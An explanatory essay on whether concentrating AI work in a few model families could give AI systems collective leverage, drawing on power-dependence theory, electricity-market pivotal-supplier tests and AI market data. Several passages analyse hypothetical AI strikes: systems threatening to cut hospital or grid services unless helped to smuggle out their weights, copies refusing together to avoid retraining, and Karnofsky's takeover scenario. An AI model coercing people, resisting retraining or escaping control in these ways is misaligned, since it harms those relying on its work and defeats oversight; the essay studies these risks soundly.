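# Does concentrating AI work in a few model families give AI systems collective leverage?

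## What leverage requires

Leverage is the ability to gain concessions by withholding something that others need and cannot soon replace. Dockworkers have it when they strike in harvest season, and oil exporters have it when their customers' tanks are low. As AI systems take over more paid tasks, they or the companies that own them might gain the same kind of leverage over everyone who relies on AI work. AI work here means the tasks that deployed AI systems do and that someone would otherwise do or pay for. Much of the debate is about concentration. A refusal or a shutdown would reach most users at once if most AI work ran on a few models from a few companies, but perhaps few people would notice for long if dozens of models shared the work.

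*Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe enough to deploy, includes an AI strike among the ways many AI systems together could cause a catastrophe. In its example, systems embedded in hospitals or the electric grid might privately threaten to shut down those services unless their developers helped them smuggle out their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

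Leverage is easier to reason about in an ordinary case, such as a firm of two hundred people that sells booking software to dentists. Its engineers write nearly all their code through AI agents, and other agents send invoices, chase late payers, and answer customers by chat and phone. All of these agents run on one model family. If it stopped working, who could ask for something in return for switching it back on, and how much would the firm give?

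The effect on the customer, the dental-software firm, depends on what has stopped. An instance is one running copy of a model, and the firm may have several hundred running at once with identical weights. If one instance refuses a task, the firm starts another. A model family is a set of models that share a maker and a lineage, such as the Claude, GPT or Qwen series. If the provider retires one model, the firm probably moves to its successor in the same family after some testing. If the whole family goes, the firm has to find another maker. The provider is the company that makes the model or serves it to customers. These can be different companies, especially with open-weight models, whose weights anyone with the hardware can download and run. If the provider's managers cut off the service, any leverage belongs to them, and the instances have no more of it than before.

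### Power as dependence

Sociology has had a general account of such situations since long before there were language models. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of treating power as something that a person or group simply has. Power belongs to a relation, he argued, and "X has power" is an empty statement until one adds over whom. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

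P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with what Emerson called motivational investment, roughly how much B cares about the goals that A helps B reach. It falls as those goals become more available elsewhere, after accounting for what B would give up by switching. Emerson used the words "directly proportional" and "inversely proportional", but he claimed only the directions and left the exact function to experiment, so his theory can't be used to calculate how dependent B is.

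In Emerson's account, power is a potential that becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not give. The dental firm's bad Monday could be an ordinary outage, which would expose the firm's dependence without anybody exercising power. A long record without AI strikes is therefore weak evidence about how much leverage exists. Power also depends on how hard a supplier is to replace, not only on how important its service is. Emerson asked whether people value the physicist over the plumber because physics contributes more to society or because physicists are harder to replace, and he thought that replaceability had played the decisive part. The dental firm has no income without invoicing, but if a rival model family can send the same invoices by the afternoon, the present supplier has little power over the firm.

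Emerson also identified four ways the weaker side of a relation can restore balance. It can care less about what the stronger party provides, cultivate other sources, give the stronger party more reason to value the relation (usually by conferring status), or deny the stronger party its alternatives. The last in practice means forming a coalition, and his historical example was the organization of labor. A customer would most naturally cultivate other sources, as a firm does when it uses several providers at once, which economists call multi-homing. Employers can do the same, with AI as an alternative to human workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labor and cognition, which is Emerson's logic applied to the human side.

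Only a coalition gives an AI instance much leverage. A single instance is about as easy to replace as a worker can be, because its provider can start thousands of exact copies within minutes. Its refusal is a problem for the customer only if the copies refuse too. Emerson distinguished a network, in which several parties merely deal with one another, from a coalition, in which they face a third party as a single "collective actor". A thousand instances serving the same firm form a network at most, and sharing weights does not settle whether they could ever become a collective actor.

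### Three conditions

Collective leverage therefore requires three things at once. The AI work must matter to the people who would lose it. They must be unable to replace it before the loss makes them concede. And the instances, or whoever controls them, must act together.

Integration, meaning building AI into a firm's daily operations, makes the AI important to the firm, but it does not by itself make the AI hard to replace or make instances coordinate. The dental firm could run everything on AI and still change suppliers in a day if it had kept its prompts, tests and data in a form that any capable model can use. Many firms will not have done so, but that depends on how they integrated AI.

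Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line* (2026) compares AIs with OpenAI's employees, who showed in November 2023 that staff can sway an AI company's management by threatening to resign. The post argues that AIs just as important to such a company would find this harder, because the company could restore them from backups, and the strikers would then have to win over the restored copies or rely mainly on human help. Current instances also coordinate poorly, because they have little ability to make their goals persist. This seems right for a strike by instances against their own maker, who holds the backups. It applies much less to the dental firm, which has no backup of its provider's model and so cannot restore it if the provider is the one withholding it.

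### Measuring how replaceable a supplier is

Concentration bears most directly on replacement. Economists' standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in a market. It ranges from near zero, with many small firms, to 10,000 under a monopoly. The US Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which produce an index of 2,600. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1* they presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. To apply the index to AI work, one would add up the squared shares of model families, after specifying whether these are shares of spending, tokens or users, because the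 results can differ considerably.

The index does not account for spare capacity, and that omission proved serious in electricity markets. Electricity is expensive to store, customers barely respond to the wholesale price, and power plants have hard limits on output. *Initial Comments on the Standard Market Design NOPR* (Blumsack, Lave and Perekhodtsev, 2002), a submission to the US energy regulator on its proposed market rules, gives a small example. A market has 100 units of generating capacity, and demand in one hour is 90. One company owns 18 units, and every other company owns less than one. The HHI is about 324, low enough to suggest healthy competition. But the other companies can produce only 82 units, so for that hour the grid operator must buy at least 8 units from the large company at whatever price it sets, or black out part of the region.

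A company in this position is a pivotal supplier, meaning the market cannot meet demand without it even if every rival runs at full capacity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) now uses two screens for market power. According to FERC's *Horizontal Market Power*, one measures a seller's share of uncommitted capacity in each season, with a threshold of 20 percent. The other checks whether the market could meet its annual peak demand without the seller. A seller that fails either screen is presumed to have market power and has to argue otherwise.

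Concentration indices and counts of pivotal companies can disagree badly. California's HHI was 664 during its 2000-2001 power crisis. For each hour, Blumsack and colleagues counted how few companies, acting together, could have set the price. One company could have done it alone in nearly 10 percent of hours, and three or fewer could have done it in almost half. PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States, had a higher HHI of 1,160 but looked more competitive on the pivotal count. The disagreement may extend beyond these two grids. According to Knittel, his 1999 work with Borenstein and Bushnell showed that concentration measures may even correlate negatively with market power in restructured electricity markets.

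Suppliers can also raise prices together without an agreement. *The Model of Pivotal Oligopoly Applied to Electricity Markets* (Perekhodtsev, Lave and Blumsack, 2002) describes identical generators that each choose between bidding at cost and bidding at the price cap. In equilibrium, each sometimes bids high, and occasionally enough of them do so at once to raise the price for all. The paper estimates that suppliers can exercise significant market power even when spare capacity equals the output of the four or five largest generators. This result assumes profit-seeking bidders who know one another's capacities, so it does not carry over directly to instances of an AI model. The pivotal test can also miss some market power, because generators can sometimes raise prices without being fully pivotal, as a surveillance committee of California's grid operator warned (CAISO, 2013).

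### The headroom formula

The same test fits AI work with a little algebra. Set the total amount of AI work at 1 and let one family do a share s of it. Suppose that every supplier could expand its output by a fraction h, its headroom. If the family stops, its rivals, who were doing 1 − s, can do at most (1 − s)(1 + h). Some work goes undone when that is less than 1, which happens when

s > h / (1 + h)

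California's grid operator calls the quantity (1 − s)(1 + h) the residual supplier index. It is the capacity of all sellers except the largest, divided by demand. When the index is below 100 percent, the largest seller is pivotal.

| Headroom of every supplier | Share above which a family is pivotal |
|---|---|
| 0% | any share at all |
| 10% | about 9% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | about 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

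So a fixed market share, such as 20 percent, marks the pivotal point only at one level of headroom. If ten families each do 10 percent of the work, the HHI is 1,000, at the bottom of the range the Justice Department calls moderately concentrated, but with 10 percent headroom every family is pivotal. The department's own example, a market split 30, 30, 20 and 20, is highly concentrated. If each family in that market has 50 percent headroom and one of the largest leaves, the other three can do 105 percent of the work, so no family is pivotal alone. Any two would be pivotal together, since the formula applies to groups as well as single families.

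The formula assumes that suppliers have equal headroom and that their work is interchangeable, and neither assumption is safe. If headroom differs, the threshold depends on the rivals' total spare capacity, and one rival with a large idle data center could protect everybody. If only some of the spare capacity can do the job, the effective headroom shrinks. For example, if rivals have 50 percent headroom but only two fifths of it is good enough, the threshold drops from 33 to about 17 percent. The threshold also depends on the time allowed, since rivals can find much less capacity within an hour than within three months. The headroom that AI providers have in 2026, like their shares, has to be established from evidence.

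Electricity is in some ways too harsh a comparison, because a grid that falls 1 percent short is in trouble at once, whereas much AI work can wait or go back to people. If customers can postpone a tenth of their AI work, the threshold with 10 percent headroom doubles from about 9 to about 18 percent. The size of the gap matters too. In the market of ten equal families, losing one leaves only 1 percent of the work undone, which gives little leverage unless that work is critical, as in an emergency room.

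Leverage also depends on who withholds the work. A generating company that withdraws takes its turbines with it, and a provider that withdraws can do the same with its chips. But if instances refused to work when their provider wanted them to continue, the provider would still have the hardware and could load an older model, or someone else's open-weight model, onto it. The effective headroom could therefore be far larger in a strike by the systems than in a shutdown their owner orders.

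An account with a second provider protects the dental firm well against trouble that affects only that firm. It helps less if a pivotal model family fails, because everyone else's backup plan will rely on the same spare capacity at the same time.

Disagreements about AI work are mostly about which of the three conditions hold. Some people think concentration turns integration into leverage, because once a few model families do most of the work, nobody else has the capacity to take it over and a single decision can stop it. Others expect competition, open-weight models and customers' use of several vendors to keep every family's share too small for its absence to matter much. A third group thinks using several vendors gives little protection, because rivals may have no spare capacity when customers need them and models from different makers may behave alike. A fourth thinks all the leverage,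 however large, belongs to the models' owners and the governments with authority over them, not the AI systems.

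## The case that concentration turns integration into leverage

People who think concentration creates leverage expect a few model families to do most AI work, and they expect the copies of each family to refuse together if they refuse at all. Each expectation needs its own argument, and so does the claim that a joint refusal would win anything.

### Why a few families might do most of the work

Training a leading model costs far more than running another copy of it, so the dental-software firm would never train one from scratch to send invoices. It would pay for an existing model and perhaps fine-tune it, which means training it further on the firm's own examples.

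Holden Karnofsky put rough numbers on this gap in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined that the first AI system able to do more or less any intellectual task a person could do from a remote computer would arrive around 2036. Using estimates from an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If the number were 300 million, a firm that wanted 1,000 copies for a year would need about 1/300,000 of the computing power used to train the system. At that ratio, hardly anyone who could rent a model would train their own.

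One model can also serve many trades. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives the example of a language model that plans holidays and checks code for errors with only minor adjustment. Economists call this an economy of scope, because spreading one capability over several lines of business lowers the cost of each. The paper concludes that economies of scale and scope will probably leave the market for the most advanced models "highly concentrated, with a small number of players". Scope also adds to leverage because the family that writes the dental firm's code might process its bank's payments and answer its phone company's calls too, so a refusal would hit all three businesses at once.

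That forecast covers only the most advanced models. A firm doesn't need one to send invoices, and if a small, older model does the job well enough, the firm may have many suppliers even while three companies control the frontier. Estimating how much AI work needs a leading model requires the 2026 market figures.

The cost argument also applies to organizations that train their own models, such as a government that refuses to depend on a foreign supplier. A failed training run is so expensive that the safest course is to copy a method that has already worked for someone else. Developers who use one generation of models to help build the next may also pass on its traits. Developers willing to take more risks will enter as costs fall, but by then the leading models will be well ahead. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, call this similarity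 homogeneity. If they are right to expect it, AI systems could remain alike even after the number of companies has grown.

Critics question whether models built with the same algorithms would have similar goals, since developers could still fine-tune them on very different data, and a model's goals may depend heavily on that last stage of training. The usual reply is that once a model is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning only directs it to a particular task and doesn't change its goals. This seems plausible for an invoicing agent that differs from other agents built on the same model by a page of instructions, but much less so for a model that a customer has retrained extensively.

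### A thousand copies

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would amount to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. People worry about AI systems collectively because of numbers like these, but the numbers don't establish that the copies would act together. Karnofsky assumed that for the sake of argument, asking readers to suppose that people kept building systems that "coordinate with each other" against humanity. That premise also let him dismiss the hope that AI systems in rival hands would balance one another, since only the total number and resources of AIs and humans would matter.

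His scenario also moves quickly from computing capacity to economic weight. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply, points out that new physical products need design, manufacture, trials, regulatory approval and sales, and that some of these stages depend on people and can't be hurried much. It also predicts that the first human-level system will hold its monopoly only briefly. If so, rivals might appear before most of the economy depended on that system, leaving the first supplier with the copies but not yet the leverage.

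The case for treating copies as one actor is that a shared disposition can make them all refuse at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of one model, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing a certain task. If they decide independently, the average number of refusals is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The chance that 30 or more refuse is about one in five million. If one shared disposition decides for all of them, the average is still 10, but there is a 99 percent chance that none refuses and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. A company that can cover for 50 missing instances would almost never have a problem in the independent case, but in the shared case it has a 1 percent chance of losing all 1,000.

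The 1 percent also means different things in the two cases. If the copies decide independently, it is the frequency of refusals, and the company can see a small, steady number of them in its logs. If the copies share a disposition, it reflects outsiders' uncertainty about whether they would all refuse, which the weights already determine. A log with no refusals is then weak reassurance, but the company can test one copy on that exact task and learn what all the others would do. Such tests would mostly miss a shared disposition that depended on circumstances the testers hadn't reproduced.

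*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and behavior that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". The company also warns that Claude's errors can repeat across conversations. This guidance shows that Anthropic expects a single judgment to take effect many times over, but it does not measure how alike the copies of Claude are.

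Real instances probably fall somewhere between full independence and one shared decision. If the decisions of any two instances have a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of refusals among n instances is

n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where p is each instance's chance of refusing. With 1,000 instances and p at 1 percent, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32. Running more copies averages out the independent part of their behavior but leaves the shared part. In a very large population the fraction refusing still varies with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)ρ), which is about one percentage point when ρ is 0.01. That falls well short of a general strike. A slight correlation produces waves of refusals, and only a strong one makes it likely that everything stops.

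Concentration determines how much work depends on each shared decision. Suppose each family makes one decision for all its copies, and families refuse independently, each with probability p. The variance in the share of work refused is then p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared market shares. That sum is the HHI divided by 10,000, so in this special case the index also measures exposure to joint refusal. With p at 1 percent, three markets compare as follows.

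| Market | Index | Chance that at least one family refuses | Chance that half the work or more stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family | 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Four families (30, 30, 20, 20) | 2,600 | about 4% | about 0.05% |
| Ten equal families | 1,000 | about 10% | about 1 in 40 million |

Dividing the work among ten families makes some refusal about ten times as likely and a very large one almost impossible. This is probably the best reason to think concentration matters in itself, beyond the importance of AI work. But the last column depends heavily on the assumption that families decide independently. If their makers copy one another's methods, as the homogeneity argument predicts, the lower two rows understate the risk.

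### Different contexts and different versions

Copies of a model share weights but receive different inputs. The dental firm's invoicing agent works from a ledger, while its phone agent responds to a caller with a complaint. If something in the ledger makes the invoicing agent refuse, the phone agent keeps working. A whole model family would stop only if the trigger reached nearly every instance, perhaps through a news event that many agents look up or a message they pass to one another. A provider could also reach every instance with a single update, but then the provider would be causing the stoppage.

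Different instructions can put copies of the same model on opposite sides. For example, Anthropic gives Claude guidance for negotiating on one person's behalf against another AI agent, which may be another instance of Claude working for someone else. Two identical systems can come into conflict when their preferences are indexical, meaning that they refer to the system's own position or client. People are also very similar to one another, and they often fail to coordinate.

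Those who expect joint refusal can answer that some goals don't depend on which client a model is working for. If a model cared how its maker treated all copies of it, the invoicing agent and the phone agent would both have that concern. The copies might not need to communicate, because each could predict the others by asking what it would do in their place. The argument is coherent, but it requires that the goals persist under very different instructions and that the copies can recognize when to refuse. Experiments on current models provide evidence on both requirements.

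A model family includes several versions from separate training runs, and at any time some customers use the newest while others stay on older ones. Suppose a family does 50 percent of all AI work, half of it on the newest version and half on two older ones. If only the newest version refuses, the share in the headroom formula is 25 percent rather than 50. Even 25 percent overstates the problem if the provider can go back to an older version. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of models it has deployed, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. It made the promise partly out of concern for the models' welfare, but it also means an earlier Claude exists to fall back on.

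This objection is weaker when successive versions share a disposition than when the disposition is a quirk of one training run. Anthropic wrote one constitution for all its mainline Claude models, though it expects to keep revising the text, and other makers presumably carry much of their training method from one version to the next. If a successor has the same disposition as the model it replaces, switching to it doesn't help the customer. Older versions might lack the disposition, but they might also lack abilities the customer's products now need.

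### From a joint refusal to a concession

Suppose, though, that every copy of a dominant family refuses work on the same morning. The dental firm can't send invoices and would pay a good deal to resume. But the firm has little that the copies could want. If they want different training, a say over their retirement, or help in smuggling out their weights, as in the hospital example from *Safety Cases*, they need the provider. So the pressure has to reach the provider through its customers, who lose money and threaten to leave, and the provider gives way to keep them.

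The provider will first try to end the refusal without making concessions. A shared disposition weakens Bayesian Investor's objection about backups, because copies restored from the same weights would have the same disposition without anyone persuading them. The objection still holds if the provider restores an earlier version or trains the disposition away. The outcome then depends on how long that takes and how long customers will wait.

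A refusal also needs a demand, because a model that only stops working has a fault, and the provider will send engineers to fix it. To bargain, the copies would have to communicate what would bring them back to work, and then return once they got it. Their demands would also have to match. If the invoicing agents asked for one thing and the phone agents for another, the provider could not settle with all of them at once. In Emerson's terms, a shared disposition might make a thousand copies refuse simultaneously and still leave them a network rather than a coalition, with no one for the provider to negotiate with.

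Any agreement would then have to last. A trade union that wins a pay rise still has its members the next year, but once a model has returned to work, its provider can retrain it so that it doesn't strike again. A provider that planned to do this could promise almost anything. Copies that foresaw this would have reason to ask for something the provider couldn't take back, such as a set of weights stored on somebody else's computers. This is partly why the hospital example is alarming.

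Economies of scale support the early part of this story, and shared weights give some support to the claim that refusals would be joint, but the demand, the settlement and its enforcement are assumptions. Karnofsky's argument did not need them, because AI systems trying to defeat humanity don't need to bargain. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky answered the objection that people could switch off the servers by arguing that the AIs could recruit human allies and obtain property and servers of their own. A strike requires less than a takeover, since the copies need only stop working, but a strike that had to outlast the provider's response might need much the same help.

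Anthropic wants one kind of joint refusal, which is for Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. In Claude's constitution, the company notes that people who did this in the past usually needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this check by doing their work. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to see itself as one, "perhaps many", of the hands that such a project requires, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. This veto would be narrower than leverage, because Claude would not be offering to resume work in exchange for something else. The constitution also rules out most of what a strike for concessions would involve. Claude may openly decline a task as a conscientious objector, but it should not secretly withhold effort, join other copies in undermining human oversight, or resist a legitimate instruction to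 pause. These are Anthropic's intentions, and it acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect.

The thousand-copy example applies to this veto too. If 1,000 soldiers each had an independent 10 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order, about 100 would refuse, and almost never fewer than 70. If copies of one model with a single disposition replaced them, there would be a 90 percent chance that none refused. Even if every copy refused, the project would stop only if its organizers could not have another model family do the work.

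## The case that competition keeps every system's share small

Organizers who lost the help of one model family could often turn to another. People who expect competition to limit AI systems' leverage start from this fact and make two separate claims. The first is that competition will keep each family's share of AI work low, so losing one family would leave only a small gap. The second is that even a family with a large share will have little leverage, because its customers can go elsewhere. They point to customers who buy from several makers, rivalry over price and quality, open-weight models, and rival AI systems that check one another. Some of these limit a family's share, and others limit what it can do with that share.

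### Buying from several makers

The dental firm could send its code to one family, its invoices to a cheaper one and its phone calls to a third. Many companies do this through a gateway, software that passes each request to a model and lets engineers switch models by editing one line. If one family refused requests, the gateway would send them to another, so no family would be indispensable.

Businesses already commonly use more than one AI provider. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, tracks its customers' AI spending. According to its report *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52 percent of the customers who used Anthropic or OpenAI used both. At the time, 34.4 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, which implies that about two thirds of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Messer's *Rent the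 model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026), a Fortune commentary, includes a chart in which the share of enterprises running three or more model families rises from 68 to 81 percent.

These figures count suppliers, though, and give little information about how firms divide work among them. A firm that sends 95 percent of its requests to one family and keeps small subscriptions to two others counts as using three. Some firms also use several models from the same maker. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway for software teams. According to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*, the four paid models that most teams used in Vercel's November 2026 report all came from Anthropic. A team could switch among those four without leaving the Claude family.

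Multi-homing can make a firm more exposed if its suppliers do different jobs. Suppose each of three families has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing in a given year. If the dental firm needs all three because each does a different job, it has about a 3 percent chance of losing at least one, compared with 1 percent if it used a single family for everything. If any of the three can immediately take over any job, the chance that the firm has no supplier is one in a million. A gateway protects the firm in this second way only if the firm has tested each family on each job.

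Few firms seem to be that well prepared. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) reported a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. In 70 percent of those cases the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and in 36 percent it took more than a month. Only 13 percent said it took almost no effort. These companies were mostly upgrading at a time of their choosing, so a forced replacement might go faster because companies would drop other work, or slower because they would all be asking the same rival for help. Ramp is more optimistic about switching, but it sells a model router, so it has an interest in the question.

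Routing also works much better for some tasks than for others. A router usually saves money by sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it, and many models can sort emails or draft an invoice. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) found that, among the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many makers' models, about 84 percent of tokens (the chunks of text that models process) went to models scoring more than 10 percent below the best one available. The six models that carried most of the volume cost about a fortieth as much as Claude Fable 5. These figures exclude traffic that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they probably understate the use of the best models.

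Spending, however, is concentrated in a few models. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that four top-tier lines, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, took 69.5 percent of AI model spending among Ramp's customers in October. If customers pay so much more for these models because cheaper ones can't do the work, then only about two companies make models that can do the hardest tasks, however many suppliers compete for business. Some of that spending is surely habit. Ramp has heard from businesses that now set cheaper models as the company-wide default because they perform well enough.

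Buying from several makers therefore limits a family's leverage over one customer more than it limits the family's share of the market. If every firm divided its work equally between the same two families, each firm would have an alternative, but each family would still do half of all AI work. Under the headroom formula, either family would be pivotal unless the other could double its output. Shares become small only if different customers choose different suppliers.

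### Short leads and mobile buyers

Competition would be a stronger protection if no maker stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held the lead in turn, for a median of about seven weeks.

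Buyers have switched to whichever vendors were ahead. OpenAI's share of Ramp's customers fell from 36.8 percent in December 2025 to 32.3 percent in April, while Anthropic's share nearly quadrupled in a year. By August OpenAI had recovered to 39.8 percent. Ramp reported that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. On Vercel's gateway, a typical model reaches its peak use within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks.

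Customers who can switch AI providers can also bargain with them. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, heard from businesses that had signed or seen contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that customers had the stronger negotiating position. The contracts rarely committed customers to unusually high spending, and those that did came with discounts. Prices also fell. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the average price of a million tokens at $0.68, down 41 percent from its peak in March 2026, and Kharazian later reported a further 21 percent drop within a month.

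However, Epoch AI counted models rather than companies. OpenAI made five of the six models with the longest leads. Its o1-mini led for 96 days, and then its o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI held the lead for more than six months, but the data show two shorter leads. Vercel's half-life has the same problem, because a customer who replaces one Claude model with the next has not changed suppliers.

The closeness of the scores is better evidence for the competition view than the number of changes at the top.

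| Model | Maker | Released | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.3 | Closed |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 161.0 | Closed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 155.1 | Closed |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 154.6 | Closed |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 152.7 | Open |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.4 | Open |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 149.7 | Open |

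As of June, Epoch AI's margins of error for the top two closed models overlapped almost completely. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.5 Pro, a customer could have found a model of about the same general ability at Anthropic. The next closed-model maker was about six points behind, a little less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

Competition over quality doesn't necessarily keep shares small, either. If all buyers moved to the best model on the day it came out, one model would do all the AI work at any moment, and the concentration index would stay at 10,000 even as the monopolist changed every seven weeks. Easy switching makes a lead temporary, but also larger while it lasts. Real buyers move more slowly, but by October 44.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok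 models. Ramp probably undercounts Google, because many firms get its models as part of their office software. Kharazian expects a three-way race. This is intense competition between a few large suppliers, which can cut prices without making any of them small.

A temporary lead gives less leverage than a lasting one. Customers who moved to a new model two months ago probably still have the prompts and tests they used with the old one, so they can go back. Tunguz doubts that buyers will keep switching this readily. He expects large companies to concentrate their contracts on one or two vendors, as they did with cloud computing, and to keep using the same model for a job once it does that job well.

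The bargaining power that Kharazian describes also comes from the provider's wish to sell. By his count, 1 percent of businesses bring in 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. In Emerson's terms, these customers and their providers depend on each other, so a provider that cut off its biggest customers to win a concession would hurt itself badly. The dental firm has little of this protection, because its fees are too small to matter to any provider. No customer has this protection if the AI instances themselves refuse, because the instances don't depend on the revenue.

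### Open weights as an outside option

Open-weight models might limit leverage even if hardly anyone used them. The idea comes from the economics of contestable markets, which newcomers can enter and leave cheaply. If a company serving the whole of such a market raised its prices much above its costs, a rival could step in, take its customers and leave when prices dropped. The company therefore charges roughly what it would if it already had competitors. An open-weight model resembles that potential rival, since anyone with suitable hardware can start running it.

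Suppose the dental firm's AI work is worth $100,000 a month to it and costs $20,000, for a gain of $80,000. An open-weight model would do the work less well, making it worth only $80,000, but would cost $5,000, for a gain of $75,000. The firm therefore stays with its present provider and spends nothing on the open model. But if the provider raised its price by more than $5,000 a month, the firm would do better to switch. If switching took $60,000 of engineering, spread over a year, the provider could raise its price by up to $10,000 a month before the firm would do better to leave. Without any alternative, the provider could raise its price by nearly $80,000 a month.

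The open model protects the firm much less against a sudden stop. If the provider cut off the service and demanded payment to restore it, and the firm needed a month to get the open model working, the firm would lose $80,000 of gains in that month and spend $60,000 on the move. It would therefore pay up to roughly $140,000 to have the service back at once. If it had installed and tested the open model beforehand, switching would cost it only $5,000 a month. Contestability depends on how quickly a rival can step in, and a rival that needs a month restrains a slow price rise far better than an ultimatum.

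Fortune (2026) reported that 6.1 percent of the AI-spending businesses in Ramp's data were paying platforms that serve open models in July, up from 4.5 percent in January. Those platforms also sell access to closed models, so the share paying for open models is probably lower. This low use doesn't show whether open models are a credible outside option, because the theory predicts that incumbents facing one will keep their prices just low enough to hold on to their customers. Prices have fallen, as the theory predicts, but Ramp credits price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic and a shift to those companies' cheaper models, and it says open models don't seem to be driving the trend.

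The outside option also has to be good enough. Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Single comparisons can show a larger gap. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that Google had released seven months earlier. Tunguz, using a different index, wrote that the best open model had reached 80 percent of the frontier score in May, up from 48 percent a year earlier. According to his notes, the 80 percent was for the single best week and the 48 percent was an average for the winter just past. The 13-week average rose from 48 to 71 percent, which is still fast.

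A model that is a few months behind may serve the dental firm just as well, since its invoices didn't need a better model last winter. Further training on a narrow task can also close the gap. Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* cites a test by Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. On 100 legal tasks, further training raised the open model Kimi 2.6 from 11 tasks fully correct to 15, while Claude Opus got 14 fully correct. The run cost $84 with the open model and $954 with Opus. A one-task difference shows rough equality at best, and both models failed about 85 percent of the tasks, so neither is much of a substitute for a lawyer on the hardest legal work. Switching models is also harder because firms build other software around the one they use. Frank Nagle, who studies the economics of open-source software, told MIT Sloan that moving to an open model may be cheaper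 in the long run but will be costly in the short run, which is when a supplier with leverage would be making its demand.

Copying an open model's weights costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs chips. If companies that host open models did 10 percent of all AI work and a model family doing 40 percent stopped, the hosts would need five times their current output to replace it by themselves. They could not buy that hardware quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

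The missing chips might already exist, however, in the data centers that ran the stopped model family. A provider whose model instances went on strike could load open-weight models onto its chips, whereas one that withdrew its service by choice could leave them idle. But if the provider rents the chips, their owner can look for another customer. Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* notes that SpaceXAI is Anthropic's largest supplier of computing power. If Anthropic closed its service, SpaceXAI could in principle rent the same machines to companies running open models, though contracts and setup would take time.

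Makers of open-weight models can't take back weights that others have downloaded, so customers keep a fallback that no closed model offers. But a maker can keep its next model closed. Alibaba has published the weights of some Qwen models but offers Qwen3.7-Max, its highest scorer on Epoch AI's index, only through its own service. If enough makers did the same, the fallback would fall a little further behind with every new closed release.

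### Rival systems as checks

Some people who favor a world of many AIs care less about prices than about the risk that a powerful system turns out to have bad goals. They argue that the makers of a single dominant system would have to get its goals right the first time, whereas a flawed system among many of similar strength would do limited harm, and later systems would replace it as people learned from the failure. Societies similarly withstand some criminals because most people don't help them.

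They also expect this balance to last. A leader could escape its rivals by repeatedly using its AI to build a better one, but if each successor takes three to six months to train, a lead of a few months allows only one or two rounds. The rivals can also combine, and together they might defeat a leader that could beat any one of them, as often happens in strategy games with several human players. A related view is that AI is a normal technology that spreads through the economy only as fast as organizations change, which leaves time to build many separate defenses instead of relying on a few guarded companies.

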